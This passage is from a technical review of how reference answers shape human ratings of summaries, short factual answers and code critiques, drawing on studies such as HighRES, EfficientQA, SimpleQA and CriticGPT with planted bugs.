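The other interpretation is that the reference narrowed what raters counted as a good summary. BART and BRIO had trained on other CNN/DailyMail articles and their references, so they had learned what the writers of these summaries tend to include. GPT-3 summarised without that training, so comparing it with a reference from the same collection partly tests how well it matches those writers' style. If the article-only scores are reliable, that style was poor, because workers rated the human references below every model.

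Other evidence suggests that these references were weak. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers produced new summaries, which crowdworkers rated much higher than the original references from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a similar collection of BBC stories. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the old references with summaries by language models, citing a finding that people preferred these to freelancers' work up to 84% of the time. This may improve the references, but it also builds a model's tendencies into the standard.

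Raters may also have started comparing words, despite instructions not to. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with its reference, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reference-only scores and −0.21 with the article-only scores. These correlations don't prove reference bias, because summaries that share facts with a reference usually share words with it too.

The experiment can't settle whether GPT-3 only had style or the target was too narrow. The first interpretation assumes that the references are reliable, and the second assumes the same of workers whose scores hardly changed when they got the article. There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions. Most likely, GPT-3's score of 3.76 was too high and its 2.74 too low, but the study can't show where between them the right score lies.

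An older experiment also found that the reference changed the comparison between systems. In *HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019), crowdworkers scored two systems' summaries of 50 BBC articles on a scale from 1 to 100. Some judged the summaries against the plain article, some against the article with important passages highlighted by other people, and some against the reference. The table shows how far the system that the researchers expected to be better led the other.

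| Raters compared the summary with | Lead on including all important information | Lead on including only important information |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted article | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Plain article | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Reference | −1.8 | 2.5 |

The lead shrank when raters saw the reference and, on one question, reversed. But Hardy and colleagues report no significance test for these gaps, and with three ratings per summary, a difference of 1.8 points could be chance. Both systems also scored 1 to 6 points lower with raters who had the reference than with raters who had the plain article. The corrected-output experiment in translation could not detect this kind of general deduction. In the summary study, raters who had the article preferred the human references to both systems' summaries, perhaps because BBC journalists had written the references and the systems were weaker.

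### A checklist of facts from the reference

The checklist in the 2022 study derives from an older method called Pyramid. As *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) describes it, evaluators split several reference summaries into short statements, give more weight to statements that appear in more of the references, and check which ones a new summary supports. The weights approximate importance, since a fact that four writers all included probably matters. CNN/DailyMail has only one reference per article, so its statements can't be weighted this way.

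Liu and colleagues call their statements atomic content units. Each contains one fact and the minimum context needed to understand it. The researchers wrote the units themselves, and crowdworkers then marked each one present or absent in a summary, with the reference visible for context. If A is the set of units and A(s) the subset that summary s contains, the score is the share recalled:

f = |A(s)| / |A|

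This formula on its own would reward a system for copying out the whole article. A second version therefore penalises summaries that are longer than the reference:

f′ = f × e^(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|)/α))

Here |s| and |r| are the word counts of the summary and the reference, and a smaller α means a harsher penalty. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score. For CNN/DailyMail the researchers set α to 2, the value at which scores stopped correlating with length. The checklist scores therefore show almost no length preference because of the formula, and this isn't evidence about the raters.

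One of the articles was about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with the Chelsea player Oscar. The reference has 29 words and yields nine units, among them that Chelsea got no penalty, that Oscar went off at half-time and that Didier Drogba replaced him. BRIO's summary has 44 words and contains seven of the units:

7/9 × e^((1 − 44/29)/2) ≈ 0.78 × 0.77 ≈ 0.60

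GPT-3's has 58 words, exactly twice the reference, and contains three:

3/9 × e^((1 − 58/29)/2) ≈ 0.33 × 0.61 ≈ 0.20

Workers who had the article preferred GPT-3's summary, by 4.00 to 3.33. That summary reported that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty and perhaps a red card, which a reader might want to know. The reference leaves this out, so the checklist gives no credit for it and the extra words reduce the score. This is a false rejection, and it is to be expected with summaries because a correct one can differ in content from the reference. GPT-3 also left out the half-time substitution, so a lower score isn't absurd.

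Some of the workers' marks also look doubtful. GPT-3's summary mentions a goalkeeper but never names him. Workers marked it as stating that David Ospina plays for Arsenal, but not that he is a goalkeeper.

Writing the units took 2 to 5 minutes per reference, or about 150 hours for the 2,500 references in the full dataset. The same units can then be used to grade any number of systems. Workers earned between $0.15 and $0.55 to check one summary, which implies roughly 45 seconds to 3 minutes each. A language model might write the units instead. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), human annotators found model-written units about as good as human ones, although the human units still worked better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts.

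Two people who split up the same reference will produce different lists, and *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises this as a threat to reproducibility. Liu and colleagues reply that every system is scored against the same list, so the writer's choices should not favour any of them. This is only partly true, because a list that counts the half-time substitution as three units and the missing penalty as one favours whichever system wrote more about the substitution.

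### Why the checklist raters agreed

The checklist's strongest result is inter-annotator agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, was 0.76 for the checklist and 0.27 for direct comparison with the reference. It was 0.22 for workers with the article and 0.35 for workers with no document.

Workers therefore agreed more when they saw only the summaries than when they also had the article. With the article, they had more to disagree about, such as whether one of its points was important enough to include in a summary.

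The checklist also removes that source of disagreement. Most people can see whether a summary mentions that Drogba came on. It is harder to judge whether the summary should mention it, but the reference writer has already decided that for the raters. When Hardy and colleagues asked ten people per article to highlight up to 30 important words, the annotators' agreement was only 0.19 on a chance-corrected scale. An alpha of 0.76 means that workers could reliably find the facts one writer had chosen, but it doesn't measure whether that writer chose well.

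Evaluators can avoid relying on one writer by drawing the checklist from the article itself. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had language models extract key facts from each document and vet them, using categories such as "public statements" for news. Raters who matched these facts to summaries reached an alpha of 0.79, but they also saw a model's verdict on each match, which may have raised their agreement.

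The same team found evidence that shared help of this kind can mislead raters. Two experts relabelled samples from an earlier dataset and from the new one. Raters of the earlier dataset had seen a single model's verdict on whether a sentence was faithful to its source, while raters of the new one had seen arguments for both sides. Judged against the experts' labels, the raters' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) was 80% in the earlier dataset and 93% in the new one. About 95% of the errors in the earlier dataset repeated the model's verdict, which suggests that raters relied on it too much. The two datasets contain different sentences, so the gap in accuracy may also have other causes.

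### Better references and current models

Carefully selected raters can also agree with one another without a reference. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested 787 crowdworkers on summaries that specialists had already scored, and kept the 167 whose scores followed the specialists' closely. These raters saw the source document and six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by current models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreement (alpha) was between 0.70 and 0.84, although the researchers reminded raters of the guidelines when agreement dropped and excluded those who kept diverging.

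Raters preferred the human summary to the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They scored it 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's on coherence. In 2022, raters who had the article ranked the human summary last.

The references probably account for part of the reversal. They included editors' synopses of Chinese novels and official summaries of European laws, which are likely to be better than the CNN/DailyMail references. The researchers also gave people up to two hours each to write 120 new summaries without AI, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five datasets. Selecting raters and asking separately about content and coherence may account for the rest. The 2022 workers had qualified for the checklist task, which doesn't require judging what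 matters in an article, and then gave one overall score.

If so, careful selection and narrower questions can do some of what a reference is supposed to do. The 2026 study cannot confirm this because it had no reference-only or no-document condition and changed the raters, questions, models and texts together. Some sources were also so long that raters may not have read them in full.

Other recent comparisons found a smaller gap between human and model summaries. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated human summaries of 48 texts from 12 genres about the same as those of four models (4.22 out of 5 for relevance, against 4.07 to 4.26). In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists ranked the human summary first of four in 52% of responses. They also correctly identified it as the human one in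 64%, so some may have favoured it because they recognised it.

It is often hard to tell what such ratings measured. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long texts. Only about half of the papers included the raters' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to be rated.

Even a better reference would reflect only one person's choice of what to include. *Not too long do read* (2025), which covers very short summaries of scientific papers, reports that human summaries scored higher than every model's on automatic measures of similarity to another human summary, and lowest when compared with the abstract of the paper being summarized. This is evidence about automatic scores, not people, but the choice of reference could likewise decide whether a rater who follows it closely prefers the human's summary or the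 model's.

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with current models. Some of the 2022 team have since tested references with model judges instead of human raters. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a reference raised the judges' agreement with human choices from 73.7% to 79.1%.

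## Short factual questions: recognising a correct answer in other words

Short factual questions are the easiest case for reference answers, because the rater only has to check whether two short answers match, without weighing style or deciding which facts matter. The reference also supplies knowledge the rater often lacks. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who judged a model's answers without a reference told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

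No published trial appears to have compared how people grade the same short answers with and without a reference. Some researchers gave raters a search engine instead and counted the correct answers that a list of references had missed. Others gave raters the reference and measured how often they agreed.

### Seven responses to one question

In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) use the question "When were the last Olympics?" to show that an answer can depend on when someone asks. Suppose someone asks it in June 2022 and the reference is "February 2022", the month of the Winter Games in Beijing.

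| Response | Difference from the reference | What the rater needs besides the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2022 | Spelling | Nothing |
| Four months ago | Wording | The date of the question |
| 2022 | Less specific | A rule on how exact an answer must be |
| 4–20 February 2022 | More specific | The exact dates, or a rule that extra detail needs no checking |
| August 2021 | Refers to the last Summer Games | A judgment of what the questioner meant |
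| February 2022, in Seoul | False addition | The host city, and a rule on false additions |
| February 2026, if someone asks again in March 2026 | The reference is out of date | A newer reference |

String-matching software can fail on abbreviated dates such as "Feb. 2022". *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that string matching often rejects answers that people accept but rarely accepts ones they reject, and that it cannot match "8 September 2010" with "September 8, 2010". People easily match such dates and also recognise aliases such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

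"August 2021" and "February 2026" are harder because they differ in meaning from the reference. A rater who follows the reference will reject them even when they are correct. A rater may wrongly accept "February 2022, in Seoul" after finding the reference in the response and not reading further.

### Correct answers missing from the list

This problem arose as soon as researchers began testing question answering on a large scale. At TREC, a US government evaluation campaign, assessors had no reference answer. They read a short string from each system, along with the news article it came from, and judged whether the string answered the question. Voorhees and Tice studied the first of these tests in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (2000) and found that assessors legitimately disagreed about some strings, but the comparison between systems stayed stable. They also suggested turning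 accepted answers into text patterns so that software could grade new systems, but warned that software can't easily tell whether a new wording changes the meaning.

Such patterns still miss correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, used them to grade seven newer systems' answers to 444 TREC questions. The systems' accuracy was 9.9 points lower, on average, when graded with the patterns than when graded by human judges.

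A list of gold answers can miss more correct responses when the questions come from ordinary users. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that used real Google queries. Each question had up to five reference answers, and software accepted a response only if it matched one of them after minor clean-up. Three raters then judged each system's answers as definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. They could search the web, and the published procedure does not include showing them the gold answer.

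Raters judged 13% of the answers that matched no reference to be definitely correct, and another 17% to be possibly correct. The best systems had more of their correct answers marked wrong. The system that people scored highest had an accuracy of 53.9% against the reference answers, 67.4% counting definitely correct answers, and 79.9% counting possibly correct ones too. Assuming raters also accepted the answers that did match, 29% of this system's apparent mistakes were definitely correct, and 56% were at least possibly correct.

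Some of these verdicts depended on how raters read the question. All three raters marked "who has the most superbowl rings" as ambiguous. They gave three different verdicts on "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is correct if the question is about teams. Two raters rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches had more rings. A reference answer would probably have made the raters agree, but only by limiting them to one reading of the question.

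Kamalloo and colleagues ran their main experiment on 301 questions from the same collection of Google queries. Two of the researchers judged 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. They could use a search engine and did not know which answers came from the gold list. A third person settled the 202 cases where the two disagreed. The judges accepted 493 answers that exact matching had rejected.

About half of the 493 answers meant the same as a gold answer. Another 15% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 21% answered questions with many valid answers. For example, one question asked for a government monopoly in the United States, and its list of gold answers omitted the Postal Service. In the remaining 14%, the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong. One gold answer named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group, but the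 correct answer was Mestizos.

These shares suggest that a rater who recognised every rewording and allowed for every difference in precision, but accepted nothing else, would still reject about 35% of the correct answers that exact matching missed. Across the 12 systems, average accuracy was 45% by exact matching and 69% by human judgment. About 35% of that gap is 8 points, so the rater would reject roughly one correct answer in eight.

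The estimate is rough because the shares count distinct answers, and several systems may have given the same one. But when GPT-4 graded the answers with the references in view, it rejected 137 of the 493, or 28%, which is close to the estimate. In the formula from the first section, m would be about 0.88, far above the 0.37 at which the invented reference stopped helping. References should therefore clearly help here, even on questions that nobody has screened for ambiguity.

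The human verdicts can also be disputed. Kamalloo and colleagues mark a model wrong for naming Jack Nicholson as the winner of the best actor Oscar in 1975, because he received the award in 1976. But the award was for a 1975 film, so another rater with the same search engine could reasonably accept the answer.

Missing answers can also change which system looks best. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, tended to answer in full sentences, which rarely match a gold list exactly. Its accuracy was 12.6% by exact matching and 71.4% by human judgment. When it was given 64 example questions and answers beforehand, the figures rose to 33.9% and 75.8%, and it ranked first of the 12 systems by human judgment but second to last by exact matching. Disagreement between TREC's assessors had little effect on the ranking because it affected all the systems about equally, whereas a gold list penalises systems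 that phrase their answers differently from its writers.

### Agreement with and without the gold answer

Bulian and colleagues used questions from SQuAD, a collection in which every answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. They showed raters the question, the passage, the reference and a system's answer that did not match the reference. Raters first said whether the two answers were completely different. If not, they said whether the system's answer would tell the questioner at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it would not, they answered two more questions about what was wrong with it.

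This test deliberately allows an answer to improve on the reference but not to fall short of it. For a question about what condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was only "HIV/AIDS". The verdict can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but not if it asks where they work.

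Raters judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. The best of the three systems that Bulian and colleagues examined in detail scored 89.8% by exact matching and 96.8% when equivalent answers also counted, so about two-thirds of its apparent errors were acceptable answers. Raters could credit an answer only for its relation to a reference, so answers that were correct for some other reason counted as failures, and the study doesn't show how many there were.

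More references reduce this loss. A small model trained to imitate the raters scored systems about 4 points higher with all the references for a question, three on average, than with just one. This result comes from a model, but a person with only one reference faces the same gap.

Two more studies report agreement between raters who could see reference answers. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared their own verdicts on a model's answers to 100 trivia questions and 100 ambiguous ones. For *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, three annotators scored 30 answers for accuracy with the reference in view. The table lists both studies alongside the earlier ones.

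| Study | Raters had | Questions | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Web search | Google queries | 0.71 (definitely correct or not) |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Web search | Google queries | 0.73 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Web search | TREC questions, after removal of ambiguous and outdated ones | 0.84 |
| Bulian and colleagues | Reference and passage | Questions about a passage | 0.84 |
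| Ilia and Aziz | References | Trivia | 0.88 |
| Ilia and Aziz | References | Ambiguous questions | 0.75 |
| *DeclineCraft* | Reference | Benchmark questions | 0.42 |

Agreement is somewhat higher in most of the studies that supplied a reference, but the type of question seems to matter at least as much. Agreement was 0.11 higher on the screened TREC questions than on Google queries among raters without references, and 0.13 higher on trivia than on ambiguous questions among raters with them. *DeclineCraft* shows that a reference doesn't guarantee agreement, although its low figure comes from only 30 answers and has a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.62. The studies also differ in raters, instructions and statistics, and in two of them the researchers did the rating. None of these figures measures whether the raters were right.

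### Rules that decide hard cases in advance

Raters who agree that an answer is only partly right may still disagree about whether to accept it, but grading instructions can settle this beforehand. Bulian and colleagues at first asked raters only whether the second answer could replace the first, and put the exact definition in the general task description. This often confused raters, and writing the definition into the question itself worked better.

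Under Ilia and Aziz's rules, a correct response must contain at least one of the reference answers, and refusals and nonsense count as wrong. If a response contains the correct answer along with other claims, the rater doesn't have to verify those claims, unless they are so irrational that they spoil the whole response.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a different scheme for SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short questions. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it does neither. A model applies these rules, but a person could too. The table applies all three sets of rules, read literally, to the Olympics question.

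| Response (reference: February 2022) | Bulian and colleagues | Ilia and Aziz | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not equivalent | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| August 2021 | Not equivalent | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| February 2022, or possibly August 2021 | Not equivalent | Correct | Incorrect |
| February 2022, in Seoul | Not equivalent | Correct | Correct |

Clear rules make verdicts consistent, but they may still be too lenient or too strict. A rule to ignore additional claims saves the rater from researching them, and it makes sense if the aim is only to find out whether a model knows one fact. But it also lets a response pass with a false statement in it, so training on such verdicts would not penalise a model for adding false claims.

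People had marked 86 of InstructGPT's 301 answers wrong, and 47 of those contained claims that Kamalloo and colleagues could not trace to a source. When InstructGPT itself graded the answers using the references, it accepted 30 of the 47, an error on about 10% of all the questions. GPT-4 accepted only nine. These graders were models, but people instructed to skip additional claims could make the same mistake.

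Graders need a rule for how precise a numerical answer must be. The original SimpleQA grader required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with an acceptable range for each question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the reference is 33.7738 and the acceptable range is 33.7586 to 33.8022. The change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

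Instructions can also let a grader overrule the reference. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) uses the reference to set the expected level of detail for some questions, but its instructions include a "World Knowledge Override" for answers that contradict the reference and meet strict criteria. This allows a grader to accept a correct answer when the reference is wrong or outdated, but only if the grader knows the answer better than whoever wrote the reference.

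### Questions with one indisputable answer

Benchmark designers can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing questions carefully. Wei and colleagues admitted a question to SimpleQA only if it had a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. They did not allow "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so a writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Writers also had to specify the season when asking about a character's partner in a television series.

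References of this quality take some work. One person wrote each question and answer with a link to a source, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites. But they did this only once per question, and the same reference can be used to grade any number of models. Kamalloo and colleagues needed 3,182 separate judgments to grade 12 systems on 301 questions without showing raters the reference, and they would have to check new answers if they added another system.

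To test the finished references, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The model grader rejected 56 of these answers. Of those, 15 were correct and 13 were wrong or incomplete. The other 28 revealed problems with the question or the reference. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two years.

Even if all 28 of those answers were correct, the grader rejected at most 43 correct answers out of 1,000, or about one in 23. The estimate for a careful matcher on ordinary Google queries was one in eight. The comparison is loose, because a person wrote the SimpleQA answers and a model graded them, but it suggests that choosing questions carefully prevents much of the false rejection that references cause.

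Screening doesn't remove every ambiguous or disputed question. When Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 SimpleQA questions for conflicting sources, they discarded 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of about 3%. The 12% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, since Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that leading models got wrong. Questions with faulty references are more likely to be selected this way, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Benchmarks that keep only the hardest questions may therefore accumulate bad references.

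The single-answer rule also excludes much of what people ask. Min and colleagues classed only 51.5% of the questions in the EfficientQA contest as unambiguous, although all of them came from real searches and had short answers. The rule leaves out requests for examples, incomplete lists, and questions about the latest season or the current champion. Wei and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a model that gives accurate short answers will be equally accurate in a long response with many facts.

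Another approach is to keep questions with several correct answers and list every answer. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators with subject expertise checked that each answer was true and that the list was complete, and a third broke ties. This works for a closed set, such as the winners of an award in a given year, but would not work for "what is an example of a government monopoly", where a rater must be able to accept an answer that nobody listed.

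## Code review: raters told which bug to look for

Because nobody can list everything a good code review might point out, the reference can be a known error instead of a correct answer. Someone puts a bug into the program and checks whether the review mentions it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used such references at OpenAI to collect training data for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques, or comments on problems in code. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) had earlier tested critiques on summaries that people wrote to mislead.

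The evidence about CriticGPT's human raters is mostly about agreement. OpenAI also trained critics with and without the planted bugs, which gives some evidence of how such ratings affect a model.

### Planting a bug and describing it

The contractors came from the pool that rated responses for ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each took a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and added a subtle bug to the answer. In the paper's example, the answer makes a list of n empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The new code appears to make n separate lists but repeats one list n times, so editing one changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

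Contractors also had to confirm that a critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one "gold critique" made from the contractor's own description of the bug. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that having one person do both jobs made it easy to tell when a critique had caught the bug.

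Collecting this data took a lot of work. The paper's token counts imply about 7,300 altered answers, each with its own bug description, and about 5,700 unaltered ones. Collection ran for several months, and a more experienced person rechecked a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. McAleese and colleagues don't report how long planting a bug took. Contractors who wrote their own critiques took a median of about 50 minutes per example, which suggests how much searching a description can save a rater.

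### Six questions about each critique

Raters answered six questions about every critique, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|
| Did it point out the bug described above? | The description |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Every serious bug in the code |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | Which problems matter |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | Whether each claim is true |
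| How concise is it? | Nothing else |
| How good is it relative to the others? | All of the above, and how to weigh it |

To answer the first question, a rater only has to compare two short texts, much like checking a factual answer against a reference. A critique of `[[]] * n` passes if it explains that the inner lists are all the same object, and fails if it is only about the function's name.

It is much harder to tell whether a critique is good. In one published sample, CriticGPT makes two substantive comments on a short encryption program, one about a library's name and one about an unused authentication tag. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the sample describes a bug that isn't there. A rater would need to know some cryptography to tell which comments are wrong.

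The known-bug question can't replace the others, because it doesn't penalise false alarms. A critic that lists twenty guesses is more likely to mention the planted bug than one that lists two. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

### Agreement on the planted bug

Raters agreed more on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when the code had a planted bug and they had its description. They often disagreed when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code and they had no bug description. Agreement on the overall rankings matters more for training because OpenAI fitted its reward model to them.

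Raters might have agreed more about the altered code even without the description. Ordinary code may contain no serious bug, so two critiques of it may differ mainly in style. Altered code contains at least one bug, usually a serious one, that some critiques mention and others don't. To find out whether the description raised agreement, OpenAI would have needed people to rate the same critiques with and without the description, and McAleese and colleagues report no such test.

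Raters can also agree more just because they share a standard. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), three researchers judged 52 attempted fixes for five bugs. When each used their own rubric, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.31, although they all knew which bug the code was meant to fix. New raters who shared a rubric reached moderate to high agreement. Neither result shows whether the verdicts were right.

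When raters judge whether a critique caught the known bug, the difference between agreement and accuracy hardly matters, because they can read a description of the bug and should usually get the answer right. They have no such reference for overall quality, and their ratings of it were biased. Contractors typically scored their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique. When OpenAI evaluated the finished critic models, it did not let people rate critiques they had written.

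Raters without a reference can also agree on a wrong verdict. When one contractor had called a ChatGPT response flawless, a second contractor without help found a serious problem in only 6% of cases. Among responses in which CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique found a problem in 24% of cases. Those responses were not a random sample, and false critiques may have misled some contractors, so the difference between 6% and 24% doesn't measure how many errors the first raters missed.

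### What the ratings did to the critic

OpenAI also trained critics on ratings of unaltered code alone. These critics performed much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed about the unaltered code too often for their ratings to train a good reward model.

That is plausible. If raters independently pick the better of two critiques 90% of the time, two raters agree in 82% of cases and the fitted reward gap is about 2.2. If they pick it 60% of the time, they agree in only 52% of cases and the gap is about 0.4, a much weaker training signal.

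Leaving out the altered code removed the bug descriptions, but it also removed many of the answers with serious bugs and, unless OpenAI replaced them, about 56% of the rated answers. GPT-4, not people, scored this comparison. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that data with planted bugs trains better critics, but weak evidence that the improvement comes from showing raters the description.

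Contractors preferred the finished CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% on natural ones. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. An earlier rater had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so neither set shows how the critic would do on natural bugs that people miss.

McAleese and colleagues report that, as a side effect of training on planted bugs, the critic learned to omit many types of error that were rare among them. Relative to ChatGPT, it did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. The raters had been asked about other severe problems too, but a rater who knows about one bug may not look hard for a second.

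The gold critiques may have contributed. They averaged 126 tokens (words or parts of words), while the models' critiques of the same code averaged 310. Contractors overrated these short critiques, so the reward model may have learned to prefer critiques that raise few issues. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the trained critic commented on fewer passages than ChatGPT did.

OpenAI partly corrected for this with a search at the time of use. The program generates 28 candidate critiques, forces the model to comment on more passages of the code, and picks the critique with the highest value of

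reward + λ × (number of passages highlighted)

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The search improved results on both kinds of bug. The planted bugs narrowed what the critic looked for, but even without the search it found more natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT trained on ordinary data with a similar amount of computing.

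### Twenty minutes to pick the working program

McAleese and colleagues mostly assume that raters who know about more bugs give better verdicts. They tested this directly on difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their accuracy, which fell steeply as the problems got harder.

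This is the only part of the study that measures people's accuracy against an independent standard, but it did not test a reference, because the contractors had critiques from a fallible model rather than a confirmed description of the bug. The critic was also an early version that wrote one critique per program, whereas the researchers had to generate many programs to find one that passed. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic couldn't spot these bugs.

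The result still weakens the case for judging critics by planted bugs alone, since a critic can do well on those without helping people judge harder code correctly. A third condition giving contractors a confirmed description of the failing program's bug would have shown how much a reference improves accuracy.

### Planted errors in research papers

Several research groups have since planted errors in scientific papers to test whether models can find them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Machine learning researchers who knew the inserted error then judged whether each of five models had found it. Two people judged each of 285 cases and disagreed on 32, for a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73.

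In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged criticisms from reviews of real papers, with no planted error to look for. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28.

Raw agreement was almost the same in the two studies, at 89% and 86%, so the gap between the chance-corrected figures of 0.73 and 0.28 is weaker support for planted errors than it looks. The chance-corrected figures differ because the experts rating without a reference called most of the criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, compared with roughly 60% in the *FLAWS* task. They had trouble agreeing on which criticisms were incorrect. That is a weakness in ratings without a reference, although the two studies also used different raters and asked different questions.

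Checking for a known error is easy enough that models can often do it. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one author judged whether reviews of an astrophysics paper had caught its planted errors, without seeing a model panel's verdicts. The author and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the author rejected. With only one human rater, we can't tell which was right. The panel that judged false alarms was less reliable, and nobody checked it against a person.

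Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, came closest to recording the same person's judgment before and after they saw the reference. Their validators, who had graduate-level training in machine learning, compared two versions of an experiment, one with a planted flaw. They chose the design they thought was sounder, then read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential.

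| First choice | Cases | Then called the flaw valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Flawed design | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Validators preferred the flawed design in 73 cases, then accepted that the flaw was real in 46 of them and declined to endorse it in the other 27. In the 46 cases, the description of the flaw may have shown them something they had missed, or they may have deferred to it. The data can't separate these explanations, because only one person judged each pair and there was no independent verdict. The other 27 cases show that validators did not always defer.

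The share who first chose the original design, 59%, doesn't reflect normal human accuracy either, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed and highlighted the differences between the two versions.

The reference can also be wrong, because a planted error may not be an error. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 14% of the pairs in their benchmark are not clearly valid, often because the altered design is a defensible alternative. Xi and colleagues checked 59 errors from each of two models and judged that 10% of one model's and 3% of the other's were not errors. A rater who trusted those references would penalise a reviewer for failing to criticise acceptable work.

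### Real bugs that nobody recorded

Researchers can use bugs that programmers have already found and fixed instead of planting artificial ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) takes this approach and includes bugs that the original reviewers missed. These bugs are more natural, but they are limited to ones that someone eventually noticed.

The code may also contain other bugs. For *Active-SWE* (2026), human experts checked whether the valid bugs that coding agents reported matched the one on record. The match rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.5, 15.6% for GLM-5.2 and 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. A rater who accepted only the recorded bug would therefore reject about nine-tenths of GPT-5.5's valid findings and about half of Claude Opus 4.8's. The match rate corresponds to m in the first section's formula, where the invented reference stopped helping below about 0.37.

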